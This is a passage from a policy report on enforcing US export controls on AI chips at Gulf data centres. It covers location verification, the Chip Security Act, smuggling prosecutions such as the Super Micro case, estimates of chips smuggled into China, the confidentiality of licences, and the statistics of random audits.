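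On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. That definition presumably includes Core42 but not a university such as KAUST. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites in person.

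Requiring a tool that was previously optional is a large step, but Nvidia has left important details open. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company gave no timetable and didn't explain exactly how it would verify location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed a penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips, which would be a sufficient penalty for most neoclouds.

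Another gap is that Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor but not attest chips from the earlier Hopper generation, which include Microsoft's H100s in the Emirates and KAUST's GH200s. The limit is in the service rather than the chip, since Intel's own software supports attestation of the H100. Fleet Intelligence doesn't list Microsoft's still older A100s as supported at all.

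### Where a chip is and who is using it

Proof that a chip is in Abu Dhabi doesn't show who is logged in, and the technical outline places adversaries who use cloud chips in permitted countries outside the scope of location verification. Verifying who holds an account also doesn't show whom that person works for.

The Dubai shell company from the earlier example is a front for a military-intelligence service in a D:5 country, but it could pass every check described so far without falsifying any of the evidence. Its manager rents 2,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi. The chips attest correctly and reply within 2 ms. The manager logs in from his office in Dubai with his own password and phone, and the logs accurately record his jobs.

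Cryptography can connect a reply to a chip, or a login to an account, because somebody put a secret key in the chip or the user's phone beforehand. No such key connects a person to a hidden employer, since a shell company can issue keys to its staff just as a real company can. To find out who is behind the account, the operator has to look at ownership records, payments and contracts, and ask people questions.

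Location verification is still useful against diversion, the problem its designers had in mind. If it makes smuggling riskier, some restricted companies will presumably try to rent chips instead, and operators' customer checks will matter more.

### Workloads and customer privacy

An operator that can't be sure who its customers are could look at what they are doing. One method, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification, is to infer the type of job from data the operator already collects for billing and maintenance. Training a large model typically keeps many chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. When customers run a finished model for the public, the load tends to rise and fall with the number of requests.

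Measuring how much computing a customer uses is easier. If the Dubai shell company uses 2,000 chips for 30 days, its bill shows 1.44 million chip-hours. A bank training a model on the same scale would have the same bill and perhaps much the same pattern of use. The operator could reasonably conclude that both were training something large, and ask each customer what the training was for.

Compliance with the November 2026 rule's exemption for shopping recommendations is harder to verify. The operator can measure how many chips a Chinese retailer uses, but usage patterns may not rule out that some of them are training a general-purpose model. Heim and colleagues also list evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer that knows what the operator is looking for can try to disguise its work.

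Inspecting the job itself would settle more of these questions, but it would expose the customer's code and data to the operator. A hospital may be training a model on patient records, and a start-up may not want Microsoft, which sells competing AI products, to examine its methods. Governments that use a "sovereign" cloud buy it in large part to prevent this kind of inspection.

Confidential computing is designed to prevent such inspection. Data stays encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor and the AI chip, where the operator's staff and software can't read it. Before sending data, the customer uses attestation to check that the protection is switched on. Extending this protection to AI chips is relatively new, according to Intel's documentation, which covers Nvidia's H100 and B200.

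The technique could reduce some risks of hosting abroad. A bribed technician in Abu Dhabi would find it much harder to copy a model's weights, and police who seized a server might get nothing readable. The customer has to trust the chips' designers but needs to trust the operator much less. The drawback is that a shell company gets the same protection as a hospital, and the operator would know little more than which account rented the chips and for how long.

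Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based location verification as highly effective and not invasive, because the owner reveals little more than where the chip is. They rate audits of the computing that cloud companies provide to customers as only moderately effective and relatively invasive. Methods that come closer to checking the customer's purpose therefore intrude more on privacy and give less certain results.

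Heim and colleagues suggest limiting closer checks to the few customers that use enough computing to build the most advanced models, which would spare most hospitals and start-ups. They also think confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove particular facts about a job, such as the type of training data, without revealing the rest. This would be a considerable improvement, but a military laboratory could truthfully prove that its front company had trained a model on ordinary web pages, and the proof wouldn't show who received the model.

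### Switching chips off remotely

An operator can already cut off a customer by closing its account, but with remote disabling, someone outside the data centre could stop the chip itself. The 2024 IAPS paper discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, much as some printers reject ink cartridges from another region. In a milder version, the chip would lose only some functions, such as fast connections to other chips, until its owner explained the problem.

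According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips need a licence to operate, and that each chip verify its licence before connecting.

Remote disabling would give the US government back much of the leverage it loses once chips are delivered. It could make a stolen chip worthless, and an operator that broke its promises could lose the chips it already had as well as the next shipment. But disabling doesn't detect violations, so it is only as reliable as the evidence used to justify it. It is also poorly suited to excluding a forbidden customer, because the next customer may need the same chip an hour later. Nor can it recover a model that someone has already copied.

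Host governments and operators would have to trust whoever held the power to disable the chips. Emirati officials already worry that an American company could withdraw a service they depend on, and a remote switch would make them worry about chips they own as well. Chips could also shut down by accident. If the surviving servers at the damaged Amazon sites had needed regular permission from abroad to keep working, the strikes might have stopped them by cutting the network.

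### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it as requiring "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and the definition includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The department would choose the mechanism, so the Act wouldn't necessarily require delay-based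 location checks.

Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea adds that existing business practices could count as security mechanisms and the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

The chip industry's main objection was that the technology wasn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, says that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the quote in its summary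 of his interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond when asked to confirm it. The objection became much harder to sustain once Nvidia required foreign neoclouds to use software that it says can verify location.

Nvidia has also argued that building controls into chips would make them less secure, using the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids these things. But the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It doesn't ban such mechanisms, but it does answer the charge that the Act would force Nvidia to install a kill switch.

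Air-gapped data centres can't reply to landmark servers, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that their owners could use on-site audits instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, considers audits too weak because "periodic" inspections may be announced in advance, which could give an operator time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman also thinks a one-year deadline is too slow. The Commerce Department could solve both problems in its own rules by acting sooner and requiring short-notice inspections.

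Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae. If Nvidia is right, a system that costs less than $15 million a year might still be worth having, but it wouldn't do much to slow Chinese AI.

The Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final defence package, according to Eastland. Both houses still have to pass the package, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

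The Act may not cover chips already installed in the Gulf, because the requirement in the committee's text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Act is also aimed at diverted hardware rather than remote customers. Eastland reports that another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. To apply them, an operator would still have to work out which of its customers were Chinese.

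## How have restricted users obtained computing power abroad?

Chinese companies rented American chips in South-East Asia and Japan until November 2026, when BIS's remote-access rule targeted the practice. They had made little effort to hide these rentals, which BIS's own advice on cloud computing appeared to allow. Other buyers used front companies or had the hardware smuggled into China, both of which were already illegal under American law.

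### Renting in the open

One of the better-documented leases was in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Nvidia had sold chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker in which the Chinese company Inspur has a minority stake. Aivres is not on the Entity List, although Inspur is. Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200 chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The racks hold about 2,300 chips, which together provide more than six times the computing power that the November 2026 rule allows without a licence.

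A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent had access to much of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka. Tencent rented the chips through an intermediary from their owner, the Japanese company Datasection. The newspaper had also named Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese companies training models in South-East Asian data centres.

These arrangements appeared lawful at the time. Hardware for Indonesia or Japan didn't need a licence if the buyer wasn't Chinese, and the Chinese customers received only computing power. *Diversion and resale*, an April 2026 estimate of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, described such arrangements as generally permitted, subject to sanctions screening and the bans on particular uses.

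BIS now says that some of these leases could have broken the rules since 2023, if the operator obtained the chips "for" a Chinese company. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Jakarta lease would be a good test of those claims. Indosat reportedly bought the racks with INF Tech in mind as the customer, which fits BIS's reading, but it isn't public whether INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing power.

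The new rule quickly affected a more recent open rental deal, in which the Singapore cloud company Aolani planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times article from late November 2026, reports that some of the project's bankers then stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and that ByteDance may drop the deal. Nvidia also told server makers such as Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, though it is unclear for how long. An executive at one cloud provider complained that the 90-day deadline was running but nobody knew how to apply for the new licence.

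ByteDance was exposed because it rented under its own name. Its bankers and suppliers knew who the customer was and could react as soon as the law changed. A company that had hidden its identity from them would have faced much less pressure, so the rule gives restricted companies a reason to start hiding their identities.

CNA reports that leading Chinese AI laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, particularly in the early stages of training. It is hard to tell how much of that computing they rent, because Epoch AI's estimate counts only chips physically moved to China. ChinaTalk's estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a know-your-customer scheme.

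### Subsidiaries and front companies

A Chinese company could also set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and have it buy the chips. The subsidiary need not hide its parent, but such purchases have required a licence since 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). When BIS published the guidance, Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get restricted chips. Some may therefore have bought chips unlawfully without hiding their Chinese ownership.

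Front companies are meant to deceive the seller. In the clearest case, Alan Hao Hsu, who lived near Houston, used his American company, Hao Global, to buy H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors said Hao Global was a shell with almost no assets, and that Hsu funded the scheme with more than $50 million from companies and individuals with links to China. He lied about the contents of the boxes on shipping documents. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu was the first person convicted in an AI chip diversion case.

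A sale from North Carolina to Texas is not an export, so the supplier needed no licence. The source of Hsu's money was the best clue to the real customer, but his supplier may never have seen it. An operator in Abu Dhabi would have the same problem with the Dubai shell company from the earlier example. It would see a payment from the shell's local bank account but not the transfer that funded the account.

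The Justice Department has brought similar charges elsewhere. In Florida it charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors say they used a company called Janford Realtor, which had never dealt in property. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three other people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand.

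In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own law for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The case doesn't depend on American export controls, because lying to a supplier to get goods is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are. Prosecutors in the Emirates could presumably bring a similar case against a customer that lied to Core42, if the government wanted them to.

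Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to classify because reporters have linked it to both rental and smuggling. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The gap of about 50,000 is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling, since some of the chips could have been in storage or on their way to a site. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that US officials have wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list.

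### The Super Micro indictment

In the largest smuggling case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged two insiders at an American server manufacturer and a broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was the broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* doesn't name the manufacturer, but Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro.

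According to the indictment, the men had a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Validated data centres had to report their inventory only twice a year, so an operator could lose that much equipment months before its next report.

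The manufacturer's compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers were in China and the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse for the auditors to see. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department inspected. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during that inspection.

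Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw, who pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November. Chang was still a fugitive in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, denies knowing about the scheme and has cut ties with all three men.

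Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and reported that Alibaba was among the final customers. Prosecutors have not publicly named either company. AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* says Alibaba denied having business ties with OBON or Super Micro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

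### How many chips were smuggled?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 25 times the total Microsoft had licences to ship to the United Arab Emirates as of November 2025.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts from public allegations that chips left the legitimate supply chain. Epoch AI added up the allegations from 2024 and 2025, reduced the total because some may be false or overstated, and then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each probably handles in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use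 middlemen.

| Estimate, in H100 equivalents | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From allegations of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that 25% is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents in public allegations by 25% would give 1.2 million. The median from the allegations is less than half of that because Epoch AI discounts doubtful claims. The plausible range for the detection rate is wide, at 10% to 80% in Epoch AI's main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

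The allegations themselves come mostly from two cases:

| Case | H100 equivalents alleged | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one defendant contesting the charges, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Press investigation of missing chips |
| Aperia | 10,000 | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
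| Janford Realtor | 126 | Charges in Florida |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 89% of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list. If Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips, the documented total would fall by more than a third. Epoch AI allows for this by giving the Megaspeed allegation less weight than the indictment.

The resale estimate is also uncertain. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes between 20 and 200 sellers, most of whom handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Much of this approach comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

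Epoch AI's combined range is narrower than the resale range partly because it averages the two estimates. Some of the same press reports contribute to both, so the estimates aren't independent and the combined range is probably too narrow. Still, other estimates are similar. Epoch AI reports that a ChinaTalk analyst arrived at 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million, though his work built on the CNAS figures too.

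Trade statistics provide some separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, since a smuggler has more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they record goods passing through a port. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, concluded from Chinese government records and trade data that restricted chips probably reached China by three routes, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

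### What the cases suggest about the Gulf

The alleged Super Micro scheme would be difficult to repeat at a working data centre in the Gulf. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought more servers than it could have used, so nobody missed them when they left. At KAUST, researchers queue to use 2,800 GPUs. If someone removed 500 of them, jobs would fail and staff would hear about it that day. Microsoft would notice just as quickly if it lost chips it was using to serve customers.

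Chips waiting for installation are more vulnerable than installed ones. Nobody is running jobs on them, and a sealed box in a warehouse looks much the same whether it contains a server or a replica. Delay-based location checks also don't work on chips that are switched off. G42 may store many uninstalled chips if it orders ahead of its April 2027 deadline.

Rental through a front company seems the greater risk at the Gulf sites, because the operator keeps all its hardware and can pass every inspection. Demand for such rentals may also be growing. If Chinese companies can no longer rent openly in Malaysia, some will presumably look for an operator that does little to check its customers, or one they can deceive.

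The Super Micro case also shows the risk from insiders and well-connected buyers. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of deceiving his own company's compliance staff, and someone that senior usually knows what the staff will check. If Bloomberg is right about OBON, its connection to a national AI programme didn't prevent the smuggling and may have made the orders look more respectable. G42's ties to its government are closer than OBON's are reported to be, but they aren't evidence that it will keep restricted users out.

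### The public record at Microsoft, G42 and KAUST

There is no known public evidence that a restricted person has used the controlled chips at sites run by Microsoft, G42 or KAUST. None of the prosecutions described above involves these sites, and Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions doesn't include any of the three operators. The closest accusation is the intelligence claim about G42 and Chinese missiles, which doesn't concern access to chips at these sites.

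This is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because most of the chips are new. Epoch AI's list covers 2024 and 2025, but KAUST's GPUs arrived only in October 2025, and the first chips under the Emirates' newer deals arrived around May 2026. Of the three operators, only Microsoft is publicly known to have run large numbers of these chips for much of 2024 and 2025, although G42 was reportedly installing H100s by late 2024.

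Investigations also take time to become public. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment that revealed the case. A search of the public record during that gap would have found nothing against the company. BIS could be investigating a Gulf operator now without outsiders knowing.

A breach involving remote access might never lead to a prosecution. If Microsoft discovered that a customer in Dubai was secretly Chinese, it could close the account and tell BIS in confidence. If the customer had rented only a few hundred chips, the operator might have broken a confidential licence condition or a private contract but no published rule, so a journalist who learned of the rental might not recognise it as a breach.

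The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no restricted person has used these sites. Suppose an observer puts the chance of such a breach at 20%, and the chance that it would have become public at 25%, which is Epoch AI's middle assumption for smuggling. Hearing of no breach should lower the observer's estimate to about 16%. If only 10% of breaches became public, which may be closer to the truth for remote access because no hardware goes missing, the estimate would fall to about 18%.

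## Why can outsiders not check the restrictions, and what would audits add?

To judge whether the restrictions work by more than the absence of a scandal, outsiders need documents that companies and governments hold and don't have to release. For example, a researcher checking whether any restricted person has an account at a G42 data centre would need the rules on whom G42 must exclude, its customer list, its logs and the results of any inspections.

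The table shows who can probably see what at a G42 site. "Supplier" means the company that sold the servers, and "auditor" means a firm that G42 pays to check its controls. Some entries are inferences, because the contracts and licences are confidential.

| | BIS | Host government | Supplier | Operator | Auditor | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the Microsoft–G42 agreement | Probably | Probably | Only if it is Microsoft | Yes | If G42 shares it | If BIS has a copy | Only summaries |
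| Licence conditions | Yes | If G42 shares them | Yes, if it holds the licence | Yes | Yes | On request | Only company statements and leaks |
| Customer list | If it demands one | If it demands one | Usually not | Yes | At least a sample | If BIS has a copy | No |
| Activity logs | If it demands them | If it demands them | Chip health and location, not users | Yes | At least a sample | If BIS has a copy | No |
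| Inspection results | Its own, and any that G42 must report | If it takes part | Its own | Usually | Its own | If BIS has them | Worldwide totals |
| Violations | Those it finds or hears of | Those it finds or hears of | Those it finds or hears of | Those it detects | Those in its sample | Those in BIS's files | After a penalty, prosecution or leak |

G42 knows the most about who uses the compute, but it also has the most to lose if someone finds a breach. Since July 2026, BIS has had fewer routine chances to ask who will use exported goods, because a new rule for the Emirates removes the need for some licence applications. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the rule would save about 50 applications a year. Exporters still file shipment details electronically, so BIS can see what was shipped and to whom, but not who rents the hardware.

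BIS can also subpoena records under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, a section of ECRA, and an American court can order compliance and punish anyone who disobeys. That threat is stronger against Core42, which has sites in the United States, than against an operator with nothing there.

### Why licence files are secret

The same section of ECRA requires BIS to withhold information that it obtains through licence applications, reporting duties, investigations and its other work under the Act, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This rule covers the licence, including its conditions. It also exempts these files from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask for US government records. BIS will therefore refuse if the researcher requests G42's licence conditions, regardless of her reasons.

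In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on an earlier version of the rule, which covered information about licence applications. ECRA's version expressly adds requests for advisory opinions. G42 will have to request one if it wants to stay on the approved list after April 2027. Outsiders will see whether G42 remains on the list, but probably not what it told BIS about its compliance. BIS has also been reluctant to explain the rule, and did not respond to a request for comment for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

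The confidentiality rule appears to bind only the government. Its text does not stop Microsoft or G42 from publishing their own licences, although a licence condition could. Microsoft evidently had some freedom to disclose details, since it published its chip quantities in November 2025.

BIS must show its licensing files to a responsible committee of Congress if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks, so Democrats did not need a majority to request G42's records. Publishing confidential material requires a majority, because the full committee must first decide that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, can also read the files but may share confidential details only with Congress.

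These rights take effect only when somebody makes a request. A law of August 2025 requires BIS to send two committees a yearly list of certain licence applications and end-use checks even if nobody asks. But under the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing*, the list covers only organisations in D:5 countries that are on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users, so BIS can leave out a check on G42 in Abu Dhabi or KAUST in Thuwal.

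Companies have a fair commercial argument for secrecy. A licence application can reveal prices, expansion plans and customers, and Core42's rivals would want its customer list. In an older dispute, the Commerce Department refused even to name licence holders, because it had promised them confidentiality and competitors could benefit from combining the names with other information. Companies might also tell BIS less if they expected their disclosures to be published. But these reasons justify withholding only some facts. A competitor would gain little from knowing how Microsoft's licence defines a restricted person, or how often somebody audits G42.

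The security argument for secrecy is that publishing controls helps people evade them. If a shell company knew that G42 looked closely at customers renting more than 500 chips, it would rent 490. Spies could also use floor plans and the names of administrators, whom they might try to bribe. This is a good reason to keep exact triggers and building details secret, but a weaker reason to hide the general rules, since BIS has published the threshold in its own remote-access rule and KAUST has put many of its procedures online. A control that depends on secrecy also won't last long, because former employees know about it.

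Secrecy can also hide disagreement inside the government. Politico reported in July 2026 that Commerce Department staff had advised against easing controls on the Emirates in 2025, because doing so could help China get American technology. According to Mail.ru's *решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность*, a Russian-language account of the story, the staff warned that G42 relied on unprotected systems that outsiders could have entered and that it used Huawei equipment and services. The Huawei claim conflicts with G42's account of scrapping that company's hardware. The staff may have relied on old information, or G42 may have kept some of the equipment. The public knows about the warnings only because people talked to a reporter, and it cannot tell who is right.

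### What silence can mean

A lack of reported breaches can reflect poor detection as well as good compliance. At one hypothetical data centre, careful staff discover that a customer is a restricted company, close its account and tell BIS in confidence. At another, ten restricted companies rent chips and nobody notices. The public record shows no violations at either site. BIS has one violation on file for the first and none for the second, so even BIS would wrongly rank the second site as more compliant if it went by reported violations.

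National enforcement totals don't help outsiders much. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, but these totals don't show whether any of the letters went to a data centre in the Gulf.

### How much would a random audit find?

An auditor can go looking for breaches instead of waiting for them to surface. Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers, five of which are restricted companies in disguise, and an auditor investigates 50 customers picked at random. The chance that all five are among the 950 customers the auditor doesn't pick is

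950/1000 × 949/999 × 948/998 × 947/997 × 946/996 ≈ 0.77,

so the chance of picking at least one is about 23%.

The auditor also has to recognise a disguised customer after picking it. If the auditor sees through the disguise half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the five restricted companies using the machines falls to about 12%. The other 88% or so of the time, the auditor would report no problem.

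The table compares this with other plans, again with invented figures.

| Plan | Chance of catching at least one if audits always see through a disguise | Chance if they do so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 customers at random, once | 23% | 12% |
| 50 at random every year for five years | 72% | 47% |
| 50 at random from the 100 largest customers, if four of the five in disguise are among them | 94% | 69% |
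| All 1,000 customers | 100% | 97% |

Concentrating audits on large customers is much more effective for the same effort. It is also realistic, because a company that wants to train a large model has to rent many chips. But it would miss a restricted company that needs only a few chips, and it would encourage others to split their rentals among several accounts.

The five-year figures in the last column are probably too optimistic. They are calculated as if each audit had an independent 50% chance of success, but a shell company that passes one audit will probably pass the next with the same documents.

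Audits can also flag honest customers. If the auditor wrongly suspects 2% of them, 50 random audits would produce on average about one false alarm and an eighth of a real discovery. The operator would therefore investigate about eight innocent customers for every disguised one it caught. That is tolerable if the investigation means another request for documents, but not if it means closing the account.

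Even a 12% chance of discovery might deter an operator that knowingly admitted all five, since the earlier example put the compliance threshold at 10%. The disguised customers would be less deterred, because each would have only a 2.5% chance of being caught.

### Inspections, customer files and computing records

How often auditors see through a disguise depends on what they examine. Avellar and Grunewald rate several checks that people can carry out, and say the ratings reflect their own judgement rather than empirical testing. They rate a check's effectiveness as high if even a well-funded organisation with links to a state would find it hard to evade, and as medium if a sophisticated adversary could find a way around it.

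| Check | Effectiveness | How invasive |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Video inspection with fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up |
| Video walkthrough that an auditor directs | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Audit of know-your-customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of the computing sold to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive |

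For an on-site inspection, the operator first hands over its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors choose serial numbers at random, find those chips and compare them with the records. If 5% of the chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the site was supposed to hold 3,500 chips or 35,000.

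The inspectors must also make sure that the chips are real. After the staged servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check their guides' identities, examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. Getting cryptographic attestation from a running chip would be a stronger check. The high rating seems right for an inspection that includes these steps, but too generous for one in which inspectors only read labels.

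Video is cheaper, but an operator could use AI to fake the footage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing every fixed camera in view of another, so that tampering with one appears on the other's recording. During a walkthrough, the auditor can make unexpected requests, such as asking an employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

They also propose a check that they rate as highly effective. BIS would order the owner to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, then return them after checking them. No one would have to enter the building, and an owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to comply. However, the host government would still have to allow the check, and an owner who had rented the chips to a restricted company could pass easily.

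An auditor has to look at paperwork to find that customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of know-your-customer checks, in which the auditor confirms that an exporter identified each large buyer's owners, screened them against government lists and resolved any warning signs. The same method would suit an operator that rents out chips. If the operator had skipped the search for owners, an audit could catch the Dubai shell company from the earlier example, whose only owner is on the Entity List. But if the shares were held by the manager's relative, who had a clean record, the operator's file could be complete and accurate without showing who really controlled the company.

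An audit of computing sold, which they call a compute provisioning audit, measures how much work each customer's chips did. The operator multiplies four numbers:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak speed used × seconds × number of chips.

For example, 2,000 H100s, each with a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations if they ran for 30 days at 40% of that speed. The auditor compares such totals with bills and usage records.

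Comparing a site's billed chip-hours with its capacity and power use is useful against an operator that hides a customer. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to sell in 30 days. If an unrecorded customer used 1,000 of the chips for all 30 days, 720,000 chip-hours would be missing from the bills, and the operator would have to explain why supposedly idle chips were drawing so much power. The comparison is less useful against a shell company that appears in the accounts under a false identity and pays its bills. A restricted company could also divide its work among several operators, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

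The two kinds of audit are more useful together. Neither a small groundwater consultancy nor a customer with 2,000 chips is suspicious in itself, but a small groundwater consultancy with 2,000 chips would justify a visit. Auditors could use such mismatches to choose which customers to investigate, which should work better than choosing at random.

An auditor of AI chips should look beyond the operator's own files, for instance to company registers and payment records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, made a similar change. Avellar and Grunewald write that its early reliance on routine inspections of particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency then began to consider a wider range of information about each state.

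The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and notice when some is missing, but counting chips would not reveal a forbidden rental because the chips stay in place. IAEA inspectors also enter a country under an agreement its government has signed, and no published agreement appears to give BIS a comparable right in the Emirates.

### BIS's staff and budget

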